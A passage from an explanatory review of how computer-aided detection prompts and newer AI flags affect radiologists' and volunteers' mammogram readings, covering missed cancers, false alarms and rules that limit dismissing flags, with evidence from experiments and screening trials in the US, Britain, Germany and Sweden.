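Showing the boxes only on request led to more missed cancers but far fewer false alarms than showing them from the start. In 1,000 mammograms, showing them from the start would catch roughly six more cancers and produce 117 more false alarms, or about 20 for each additional cancer caught. The volunteers asked for the boxes only 34% of the time, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. When they asked, they missed about the same share of cancers as when the boxes were shown from the start. Much of the drop in false alarms probably occurred because the volunteers never saw most of the false boxes.

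Always showing the boxes after a first look gave the lowest miss rate, and Kunar recommends it as the default for clinics. The comparison with showing the boxes immediately is more reliable, because the same people did both. The comparison with showing them on request is between two experiments, and Kunar urged only the group in the second to take their time.

### Which cancers the first look saved

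The second experiment found an overall gain of eight points from looking first, but the effect depended on the prompt. When the box was on the cancer, people who had looked first did worse, missing 11% compared with 6% for those who had not. When the box was in the wrong place, they did better. When there was no box, the difference was not significant. This last result is the most relevant to the no-downgrade rule, which matters most for cancers without a prompt.

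The gain on cancers with misplaced boxes also may not mean that the volunteers saw more cancers. They did not have to point to the cancer, so a "present" answer counted as correct even if they were responding to the wrong spot. They spent about 1.25 seconds on the first answer and only half a second on the second, which is hardly enough time for a new search. Kunar thinks it more likely that they assumed the box marked something they had missed. If so, some of these correct answers resemble the cases in which British readers recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless area.

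Kunar's statistical analysis supports this. Looking at the mammogram before seeing the prompts did not make the volunteers better overall at telling cancers from normal tissue, but it did make them more willing to say "present". That should also have led to more false alarms, and Kunar calls the lack of an increase puzzling.

Whether a first look helps also depends on how accurate the software is. It lowered the volunteers' detection of correctly prompted cancers by five points. If Kunar's averages count every cancer equally, they imply a gain of more than 25 points on the other cancers, and looking first would stop helping once the software correctly prompted about 85% of cancers. If the averages instead give the three kinds of prompt equal weight, the break-even point is nearer 75%. Both figures are below the 90% reported for the ImageChecker but well above the 42% that Brenner's team found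 for subtle cancers. These estimates are rough, because people would presumably treat more accurate software differently.

Kunar suggests that people reject correct prompts after looking first because they become attached to the answer they have already given. Kunar proposes reminding readers to consider every prompt properly, and perhaps sending prompted cases to arbitration. Arbitration would be close to the mild binding-flag rule, but Kunar did not test it.

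The experiment did not enforce the no-downgrade rule either. Volunteers could change their first answer in both directions, so someone who had said "present" could see no box and switch to "absent". The program stored both answers, but the published error rates do not show how often people made that change. It would be easy to apply the rule to the stored answers by counting every first "present" as a recall, but volunteers might have said "present" less often if they had known they couldn't take it back.

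### A less thorough first look

Kunar compared showing prompts after a first look with showing them at once. The no-harm argument for older CAD depends on a different comparison, between a first look before prompts appear and reading without CAD. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, made that comparison with 52 untrained volunteers, who searched computer-generated images for clusters of microcalcifications. An eye tracker recorded where 48 of them looked.

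The volunteers covered significantly less of the image before prompts appeared than they did when there were no prompts. This is direct evidence for reduced search, at least among amateurs, but it did not clearly lead them to miss more targets. With prompts, they found more of the clusters that the software marked, and there was no significant difference for the clusters it left unmarked.

Kunar took the good results of the first look as evidence against a safety-net effect. But neither 2022 experiment had a condition without prompts, so they can't show whether the first look was as careful as unaided reading. Both findings could be right, because people may search less when they know prompts will follow and still do better than people who see the prompts immediately.

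A less thorough first look also makes older estimates of CAD's benefit harder to interpret, and Du-Crow and colleagues warn that studies should allow for it. In the approval trial of Second Look, for instance, some of the recalls added after the marks appeared may have been ones the radiologists would have made without CAD.

Searching less may do more harm when the marks are visible from the start. Health Imaging's article *Missing the mark* describes an eye-tracking study in which people with CAD examined less of the search area than people without it. In the study's first experiment, people with CAD found 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones, while people without CAD found 81%. This 25-point gap for unmarked targets contrasts with Du-Crow's null result, but the tasks were different, and Kunar's direct comparison found no significant advantage in a first look without CAD when the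 prompt was missing.

### Prompts on request

Prompts shown on request have appeared to work better with mammogram readers than with Kunar's student volunteers. According to Kunar, Hupse and colleagues found them more effective than ordinary prompts for detecting masses, but the test set contained many cancers and readers saw some mammograms more than once. Hupse's readers, like Kunar's volunteers, made limited use of the option. An earlier reader study of the same approach also found a significant improvement in detection, and the average reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds a case without CAD and 85.9 with it. Drew's team found that letting people ask for prompts reduced the harm from wrong ones, but participants earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to ask.

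In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had about 40 untrained volunteers search 100 synthetic images without help and 100 in which they could click on any spot to see whether detection software had marked it. If it had, a circle appeared with a confidence score. The software had marked 90% of the clusters, but the volunteers found no more of them with it (65.7%) than without it (67.3%). Their coverage of the image did not change significantly either.

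The typical volunteer's clicks uncovered only 15 of the 36 correct prompts, which helps to explain this result. People can't ask about a cluster they haven't noticed, so prompts on request give little protection against oversights and mainly help readers judge something they have already seen.

Prompts revealed by a click are also very persuasive. When a click revealed a false prompt, the volunteers marked the spot as a cluster about 71% of the time. In the earlier experiment with ordinary prompts, they had acted on only 14% of the false ones. A prompt is harder to dismiss when it confirms an existing suspicion, although the software's prompts were also a little more trustworthy this time. When a click revealed nothing, the typical volunteer marked the spot in about 1% of cases. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

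Here readers relied on the absence of a prompt, which the no-downgrade rule could hardly prevent. They click on a spot out of curiosity or doubt, and most clicks were on spots where there was nothing to find, so a service that treated every click as a decision to recall would recall almost everyone.

In a second experiment, some images also carried a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to contain a cluster. The volunteers spent longer on images with high scores and made more false positive errors on them, over a third more when the score was above 7. They did not find significantly more clusters. It would be useful to know whether radiologists respond the same way to the scores current AI systems show.

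### Warnings, wording and accuracy figures

iCAD told radiologists that a missing mark should not influence their judgement. In 2023 Kunar's laboratory tested how well people follow instructions of this sort. A mild warning that prompts could cause people to miss cancers had no detectable effect. In the next experiment, the researchers told one group that the prompts were often wrong and that they should ignore them, and told another group to use them. Half of the mammograms contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms, but they did no better on cancers without a prompt.

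When the researchers repeated the experiment with cancers in only 10% of the mammograms, the strong warning reduced false alarms and left misses unchanged. Even participants told to ignore the prompts found prompted cancers more easily than unprompted ones. A sentence in a manual is unlikely to work better than a warning people read just before they start.

The laboratory then replaced the boxes with a message about the whole mammogram. Across four experiments with 152 volunteers, the message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). It appeared either only on suspicious images or on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the rest. Volunteers missed more cancers when every image had a message. They did best when the software showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. False alarms did not differ significantly between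 the versions.

Telling readers explicitly that an examination is clear may therefore be more dangerous than telling them nothing. This is a problem for AI that scores every examination, because a low score is a kind of all-clear. A service that wanted to avoid weakening readers' suspicions could show only high scores, though these experiments did not test that arrangement with scores.

Telling people how accurate the software is might help them give a missing prompt the right weight. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested this in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, with 645 people recruited online. Each person judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. The software correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. At each level of accuracy, one group was told the figure and another was not. A seventh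 group had no prompts.

Knowing the software's accuracy made no difference to misses, but it increased false alarms in the groups with the two less accurate systems. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information may have made people trust the software too much, or that people stopped using it when they learned how poor it was. The second explanation seems to fit better, because the groups with more false alarms performed much like the group without prompts, and false alarms did not increase with the most accurate system.

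The groups that did not know about the poor accuracy are more relevant to the no-downgrade rule. They needed stronger evidence to say "present" than the people without prompts did, which is consistent with a raised threshold. However, their miss rates were not significantly different, and with only 12 cancers per person, a moderate difference would be hard to detect.

### What student volunteers can tell us

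Volunteers have time for experiments in which cancers are fairly rare and for comparisons of several designs. Professional readers are also susceptible to the same influences. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 points when the AI missed the cancer.

The sizes of the effects may differ for radiologists. Kunar's volunteers took little more than a second to give a first answer, whereas readers in the study of prompts on request took more than 80 seconds a case. In the first 2022 experiment, Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second, too soon for anyone to have examined the image. The volunteers also raised false alarms on 17–30% of normal mammograms, several times the rate in any European screening programme. Motivation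 probably accounts for some of this, since radiologists have far more reason than students to care about the result. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) links stronger motivation to a smaller low-prevalence effect, based on similar experiments with cancers pasted into 4% of mammograms.

The pasted-in cancers are a bigger limitation for this topic. Kunar reused the same four and placed them so that anyone who looked directly at one could recognise it. Missing such a cancer is mostly a failure of search. The no-downgrade rule matters for doubtful findings that a reader has already seen, and these experiments contained few of them. The false prompts were also unrealistic because they were placed at random, while real software tends to mark things that look a little like cancer. I expect experienced readers would dismiss a random box faster than the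 students did, and have more trouble with a plausible one.

Results from professional readers may answer some of these questions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared how screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, and tracked where they looked. In July 2025 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) announced that the team was running further studies on whether AI information should appear as soon as a case opens or only on request.

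None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read with or without the no-downgrade rule. Kunar's second experiment could do so with a small change: the program would lock a first answer of "present" for half of the volunteers. A version with radiologists would need doubtful cancers that the software had missed, and a third group reading without prompts, to show whether the lock made radiologists more reluctant to answer "present" at first.

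## Older computer-aided detection in clinics, and the correct prompts that readers dismissed

CAD became routine in American clinics before anyone knew how well it worked there. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare.

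Researchers studied these pre-deep-learning systems in two main ways. In sequential studies, each reader made one decision before seeing the prompts and another afterwards. In comparative studies, researchers compared readings with and without CAD. Sequential studies nearly always made CAD look useful, while comparative studies seldom did, partly because of the no-downgrade rule.

### A decision before the prompts and another after

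The best-known sequential study, which Freer and Ulissey published in 2001, covered 12,860 women at a community breast centre. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% after readers saw the prompts, and the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49. That is about 150 extra recalls for eight extra cancers, or about 19 recalls for each. Bornefalk later fitted his model of recall thresholds to the study's results.

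The software marked 40 of the 49 cancers. Those 40 presumably include the eight that the radiologists found only with its help, so the nine it left unmarked were all among the 41 that they found alone. Without the no-downgrade rule, a radiologist might have taken a missing prompt as reassurance and withdrawn some of those nine recalls. The rule may therefore have protected up to nine cancers in this study, about as many as the prompts added.

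The rule also limits what a sequential study can show. Because the second decision can only add recalls, the number of cancers found cannot fall after the prompts. The reader in the earlier example would find 75 of 100 cancers without CAD, but she finds 70 at a less careful first look and 73 after the prompts. A sequential study would record a gain of three cancers, although she has found two fewer than she would have without CAD. The study has no separate reading without CAD, so it cannot show whether readers raised their threshold for recall or searched less thoroughly.

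Robert Nishikawa described two opposing biases in CAD studies in a talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011). Radiologists who know they will get a second look at a mammogram may read it only cursorily at first, which makes CAD look better than it is. Radiologists in a study they mean to publish may instead read with unusual care so that the software does not show them up, which leaves fewer missed cancers for the prompts to catch. The published work did not show which bias was stronger.

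Fiona Gilbert's team found a partial remedy in withholding the prompts in a small share of cases. Readers knew they would have to decide some cases without prompts, so they had a reason to search every mammogram properly. But the team also points out that no study of CAD can separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of looking at the mammogram twice.

Nishikawa pooled seven large sequential studies and found that CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and the recall rate by 12.4%. These are relative increases, so a reader who found 75 of every 100 cancers without CAD would find about 82 with it.

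### Comparing readings with CAD and readings without it

Many studies compared the years before a clinic bought CAD with the years after. A 2004 study by Gur and colleagues, larger than Freer and Ulissey's, found only 1.7% more cancers with CAD. Nishikawa argued that such comparisons are bound to show little gain even if CAD works, because a cancer that a radiologist misses one year can still be found the next.

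He illustrated this with a population in which 100 new cancers appear each year. Radiologists without CAD miss 20 of them but find all 20 at the following screen. Introducing CAD halves the number they miss.

| | New cancers | Left from the year before | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

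The detection rate rises for one year and then returns to its old level, even though ten women a year now have their cancers found a year sooner. Nishikawa therefore wanted such studies to measure tumour size and stage instead of the detection rate.

The argument holds only if every missed cancer stays undiagnosed until the next screen. If half of them caused symptoms first and became interval cancers, screening would find 90 cancers a year before CAD and 95 a year in the long run with it. The detection rate would then reflect a lasting benefit, but only at about half its true size. A study would need a great many women to detect a difference that small.

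Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) also measured sensitivity, by linking mammograms to cancer registries. They studied 43 clinics in three American states from 1998 to 2002. In the seven clinics that adopted the ImageChecker during that time, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but cancer detection hardly changed. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study questions accuracy of breast CAD* (2007) reports the team's estimate that CAD caused 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed.

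That estimate is uncertain because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance. The extra recalls and biopsies are much more certain. The radiologists were also new to the software. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, they had read an average of 821 mammograms with CAD, while the nine radiologists in a more favourable study by Gromet had read 13,201 each. Gromet found that one radiologist with CAD recalled fewer women than two radiologists had, and sensitivity stayed high. It was about 90% with CAD, compared with about 81% for the first of the two readings on its own, though the two groups included different women.

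A later comparison avoided most of the learning period. It covered 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. The table shows its results alongside those from Fenton's seven clinics.

| | Seven clinics before CAD | Same clinics with CAD | Digital, without CAD | Digital, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
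| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Only the last difference between the two digital columns was significant. Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. It often appears as specks of calcium, which CAD marks well. Finding more of it may help some women but lead to needless treatment for others.

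The sensitivity measured in these studies only partly answers Nishikawa's objection. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram, and in the digital comparison they stopped counting at the next screen if that came sooner. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked and then found at the next annual screen would not count as a miss. In Nishikawa's imaginary population, measured sensitivity would be 100% with or without CAD.

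In July 2011 Fenton and other colleagues published a larger study, of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. Radiology Today reports that CAD lowered specificity without improving detection, and that invasive cancers were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes when CAD was used. If CAD had been bringing many diagnoses forward by a year, some of these measures should have improved.

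### What the records reveal about the no-downgrade rule

None of these studies compared clinics that enforced the no-downgrade rule with clinics that did not, but the recall rates allow an indirect check. If radiologists read as carefully as they would without CAD and never withdraw a recall, prompts can only raise the recall rate. If recalls had risen at the pooled rate from the sequential studies, the 9.1% recall rate without CAD in the digital comparison would have become about 10.2% with CAD, but the actual rate with CAD was 8.7%.

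The missing recalls could mean that radiologists with CAD raised their thresholds at the first look, or that they broke the rule and decided not to recall women whose mammograms had no prompt. They could also reflect only differences between the women and radiologists in the two groups. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD provide a closer comparison. With CAD, their sensitivity was 83.3% and their specificity 90.7%, while both were 89.6% without it. Readers who became more reluctant to recall women would also miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as these radiologists did with CAD.

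The loss of sensitivity was significant, but it was found in a subgroup whose typical radiologist used CAD for 93% of examinations. The readings without CAD were therefore comparatively few and may have come from other workplaces or easier cases. The gain in specificity was not significant. In Fenton's clinics, by contrast, the recall rate rose, and by far more than in Freer and Ulissey's study. Perhaps radiologists who are new to CAD act on many false prompts and become more selective as they get used to it, but no one followed the same radiologists for long enough to find out.

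The registries record only the final assessment of each mammogram, so a woman whose recall the radiologist withdrew looks the same in the data as one the radiologist never meant to recall. Even if it were certain that readers had detected fewer cancers, the data would not show whether the rule had failed or readers had ignored it.

Sequential studies record each reader's decision before and after CAD, and one suggests that readers rarely withdraw a recorded recall. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes an experiment by Elodia Cole and colleagues in which 29 radiologists rated mammograms first without CAD and then with it. Each radiologist read 300 cases, half of them cancers, with one of two commercial systems. The radiologists kept the same cancer rating after seeing the prompts in 97.6% of cases with one system and 98% with the other.

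Readers changed their ratings, up or down, in only about 2% of cases, so they withdrew recalls in at most about 2%. The true figure was probably much lower, because average sensitivity rose by two points and specificity fell by one or two, so most of the changes that mattered were towards recall. If readers in clinics behave similarly, a strict ban on withdrawing recalls would alter very few decisions, and any serious harm from CAD would have to come from the first look.

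### One reader with CAD against two readers

British researchers had a more practical reason to test CAD, because there were too few people to read every mammogram twice. Gilbert's team ran the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II) at three English screening centres in 2006 and 2007 and published the main results as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008).

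The team randomly assigned 31,057 women to have their films read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or both ways, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 28,204 women with complete results whose films were read both ways. This design avoids Nishikawa's objection because both arrangements were tested on the same cancers at the same time. The 27 readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers. All had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, according to the systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*.

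| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers, but recalled about 140 more women. Arbitration may explain part of the difference in recalls. It settled disagreements between the two readers, according to NEJM Clinician, while the reader with CAD had no such check on false alarms. In AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), Gilbert said that services using CAD should add arbitration to keep recall rates low.

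The two arrangements had similar totals but didn't catch all the same cancers. Both caught 170, while only the two readers caught another 29 and only the reader with CAD caught another 28. Two readers were better at finding cancers that appeared as distorted tissue, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a news report on a follow-up by Jonathan James and colleagues. The software marked only half of these cancers, but it marked every cancer that appeared as calcium specks.

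CADET II overstates the sensitivity of both arrangements because it counts only the 227 cancers that at least one of them found. It also had no large group in which one reader worked without CAD. The readers were experienced, and one of them working without CAD might have come close to the same result, so the trial's results can't establish how much of the single reader's success was due to the prompts.

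Neither the trial's summary nor AuntMinnie's account mentions a ban on withdrawing a recall. In the team's earlier study of films from 1996, readers recommended for or against recall only once, after seeing the prompts. If CADET II followed the same procedure, it would have no record of withdrawn recalls.

### How often readers dismissed a correct prompt

CADET II is more informative about binding flags because the researchers checked what the single reader had done with each correct prompt. AuntMinnie reports that, among 201 cancers with known prompt data, the reader failed to recall 16 that the software had marked correctly. Those 16 were about one in 11 of the correctly marked cancers. An earlier analysis, in AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, put the figure at 12%.

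Readers dismissed correct prompts on 5% of masses and 10% of calcium clusters, but on four of the seven distortions. They also ignored 12 of 31 subtle cancers. Breast density, tumour size and the number of prompts made no clear difference, and Gilbert said she could not explain why readers were inconsistent.

Most correct prompts fall on tumours that the reader has already noticed and would recall anyway, which helps explain why the figure is only one in 11. A binding-flag rule matters only for cancers that she would otherwise pass. The trial undercounts these, because it could confirm that a dismissed prompt was correct only if the two other readers had recalled the woman.

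Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) measured dismissals more directly in *Clinically missed cancer*. They had eight radiologists read 300 old film examinations with and without CAD. Radiologists in the clinic had missed cancers in 66 of these examinations. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the study, the software correctly marked an average of 13 cancers that a radiologist had overlooked without CAD. On average, the radiologist acted on 3.75 of those prompts and ignored the other 9.25, or 71%.

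These figures give a realistic rescue rate, the share of cancers missed at first look that a reader then recalls because of the prompts. Without CAD, the radiologists missed about 30 cancers each. The prompts rescued about an eighth of these, raising sensitivity from 55% to 61%. If every prompt had required a recall, sensitivity would have reached about 74%, but most of the healthy women would also have come back for tests.

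Cole's experiment implies an even higher rate of dismissal. One of the two systems marked 75% of the cancers, while the radiologists using it found 49% before they saw the prompts. At least 26 of every 100 cancers were therefore correctly marked but not yet recalled, yet the prompts raised the radiologists' sensitivity by only two percentage points. With the other system, the figure was at least 22 in 100, and sensitivity again rose by two points. On average, radiologists dismissed the correct prompts for more than nine in ten of these cancers.

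These experiments used unusually difficult cancers. In *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour* (Gilbert, McGee and colleagues, 2005), readers acted on 76 of 83 correct prompts for cancers found at the original screen, 9 of 16 for cancers found between screens, and only 2 of 7 for cancers found in the interval after the following screen. Some of those later cancers were probably invisible in 1996.

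### Why readers dismiss them

Readers had good reason to expect any given prompt to be wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*, the software in Nishikawa's study made about 600 false marks, and the average radiologist recalled only about ten more women with CAD than without it. For every correct prompt on an overlooked cancer that the average radiologist ignored, she also ignored around 60 false ones.

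The ratio of useful to false prompts is far worse in a clinic. Nishikawa estimated that radiologists miss fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, a British reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would miss at most five. If the software marks about four in ten of those, as it did in his study, she will see at most two useful prompts a year among roughly 10,000 false ones. If she also recognises only a third of the useful prompts, she may read for more than a year before CAD helps her find a cancer she would have missed. Nishikawa and colleagues thought this was why radiologists were slow to gain confidence in CAD.

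When Fenton's results came out, William Poller, a radiologist in Pittsburgh, said, "you have to be willing to say a mark by CAD isn't important." But after correctly dismissing thousands of marks in a row, it is hard for a reader to act on the one that marks a cancer, especially when it looks much like the others. In CADET II, readers dismissed prompts on subtle masses and distortions, the cancers that most resemble harmless tissue.

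Another reason is that readers see many of the cancers they miss but misjudge them. Gilbert and colleagues cite reviews of interval cancers in which readers had wrongly dismissed at least 40% of the visible abnormalities as benign or normal. A prompt on such an area gives the reader little new information.

Experience may make dismissal more likely, though the evidence is mixed. The less experienced radiologists in Nishikawa's study ignored fewer correct prompts and gained more from CAD. In CADET II, the less experienced readers using CAD recalled more women than pairs of readers did, and seemed to find more cancers. Cole found no link between experience and benefit. But eight of the 29 radiologists in that experiment improved significantly, and Cole suggested that some people need a second look more than others.

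Readers do seem to respond when a prompt conveys more than a location. The version of the ImageChecker that Gilbert's team used on the 1996 films drew larger marks where it calculated a higher probability of cancer. Readers recalled 49 of 52 women whose cancerous masses had a large mark, compared with 17 of 24 whose masses had a small one. They also recalled 10% of healthy women with a large mass prompt, compared with 5% of those with a small one. Gilbert and colleagues could not rule out that the tumours with large marks were easier to recognise, and they called for a randomised trial of variable-size prompts.

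## Trials of newer AI systems whose flags are harder to dismiss

Nearly all prompts from older CAD were false, but a service using newer AI can limit its strongest flags to one or two women in every hundred and set stricter requirements for readers to dismiss them.

Recent trials differ in how easily readers can dismiss the AI's flags. Under the loosest protocols, the reader may simply ignore them. A stricter protocol warns the reader when she passes as normal an examination that the AI rates highly suspicious. Others send every flagged case to further readers, regardless of her opinion. The strictest makes recall the default unless the flag is obviously false. None of these protocols makes flags strictly binding, because a human can still dismiss any of them.

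### A warning after a "normal" reading

In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses the case if either finds it suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that added AI to this arrangement at 12 sites. The radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each examination.

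The software tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist. For the 1.5% it scored as most suspicious, it also had a "safety net" that stayed hidden while the radiologist read the images. If she called one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert marked the worrying area, and she had to accept or reject the alert.

The safety net could add suspicions but not remove them, which is much like the aim of the no-downgrade rule. A radiologist who had already found something suspicious never saw an alert, so the lack of one gave her no reason to change her mind. The "normal" tags could still make her less suspicious, because she could see them before she started reading.

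Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepting 1,077 and rejecting 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls for each cancer. Freer and Ulissey's study of older CAD found about 19 recalls for each cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other may have sent some of the 204 to the conference anyway. But the number is consistent with the comparison between groups. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

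The team plans to use two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the rejected alerts were correct. A mild binding-flag rule would have sent all 1,156 rejected alerts to the consensus conference. The AI group already had 32,341 conferences, so the rule would have increased that number by less than 4%.

PRAIM was not randomised, and some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. It also makes one of the less favourable results harder to interpret. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with AI and 25 in 107,164 without it (1.3 and 2.3 per 10,000). Perhaps they read the tagged examinations too quickly, since they typically spent 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on those with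 neither a tag nor an alert. But they recalled slightly more of these women with AI than without it, so the tags do not seem to have made them generally reluctant to do so. With so few cancers, chance is also a plausible explanation.

### Compulsory review by other readers

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of 55,581 women tested how AI would affect cancer detection and false positives in real screening (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The AI acted as an independent reader alongside two radiologists, who could not see its results while they read. A flag from the AI alone was enough to send a case to a consensus discussion. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

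The consensus panel could still dismiss the AI's flags, and it recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by a radiologist. But Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that cancer was more common among the recalled women whose flag came from the AI. The panel seems to have wanted stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. If so, it could have recalled more of the women flagged by AI and still found cancer in a reasonable share of those recalled.

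That conclusion is uncertain, because the women the panel recalled may have been very different from those it did not. The AI might have flagged some clear cancers and many normal mammograms, with little in between. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledged that the lower recall might reflect less obvious signs on the images rather than mistrust. They planned to compare interval cancers among the women the panel did not recall.

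In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on 15,356 women in one German screening unit. Any examination with the AI's top score of 10 went to the consensus meeting. This added 861 cases to the 1,403 that the radiologists had referred and led to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers.

Nine of those ten were invasive cancers of a type that tends to have a better prognosis. The AI gave lower scores to 13 of the 115 cancers in the study, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Finding such cancers depends on a human reader suspecting them, whatever the rule about flags.

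*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which readers did not see the AI's opinion until they had finished routine double reading and any arbitration. The AI then flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women whom the readers had not recalled. After further review, 55 of them were recalled and 11 were found to have cancer. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so a human reader had presumably been suspicious before the arbitrators decided against recall, and the AI's flag prompted another review.

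The reviewers dismissed most flags quickly, spending no more than 30 seconds on 63% of them. In just over half of the dismissed cases, they saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign.

The AI did much worse at another British site. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader for breast cancer screening exams* reports that, of nearly 10,000 women, the AI flagged 1,135 whom human readers had passed. The site recalled one of them, and she did not have cancer. Readers also found eight cancers that the AI had not flagged.

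| | Flags on examinations that readers had passed | Recalls | Cancers | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, alerts shown | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |
| German third-reader study | 861 | 149 | 10 | 14 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4 |
| Other British site | 1,135 | 1 | 0 | – |

PRAIM counts a flag if one radiologist had passed the examination, while the other studies count flags only if both human readers had passed it or arbitrators had cleared it. This makes PRAIM's results look better, but the gap is still striking. About a quarter of PRAIM's alerts ended in a recall, although a single radiologist could reject them, compared with only 4% of flags in Aberdeen, where review was compulsory. The AI's selectivity probably matters more than the strictness of the rule. PRAIM's safety net covered 1.5% of examinations, whereas the AI in Aberdeen marked 14.6% for recall.

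The table can't show how many dismissed flags were correct. A site that recalls one in 1,135 flagged women leaves the other flags almost untested, so only later diagnoses can show whether the readers were right to dismiss them.

One radiologist, rather than a panel, can sometimes carry out compulsory review. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added AI to double reading in Hungary, and a single further radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. Lehnen and colleagues put the increase in cancers detected at 7%.

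### A default of recall

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden went furthest in making AI flags hard to dismiss. Its AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The highest-scoring 1% were labelled "extra high risk". Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that readers were told to recall these women "except for obvious false positives". When the trial began, AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* described these women as "automatically recalled", with the same exception. In practice, radiologists always made the final decision.

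Readers could see the computer's score from the start, so it could have influenced their first look at the images. They turned on the marks for suspicious areas only after examining the images without them. The trial's reports do not mention a ban on withdrawing a recall.

The researchers wanted high scores to make readers more willing to recall and low scores to make them less willing. They expected this to reduce misses in the high-score group and false alarms in the low-score group. The makers of older CAD meant its marks only to send readers back to areas they might have overlooked, not to change their general willingness to recall.

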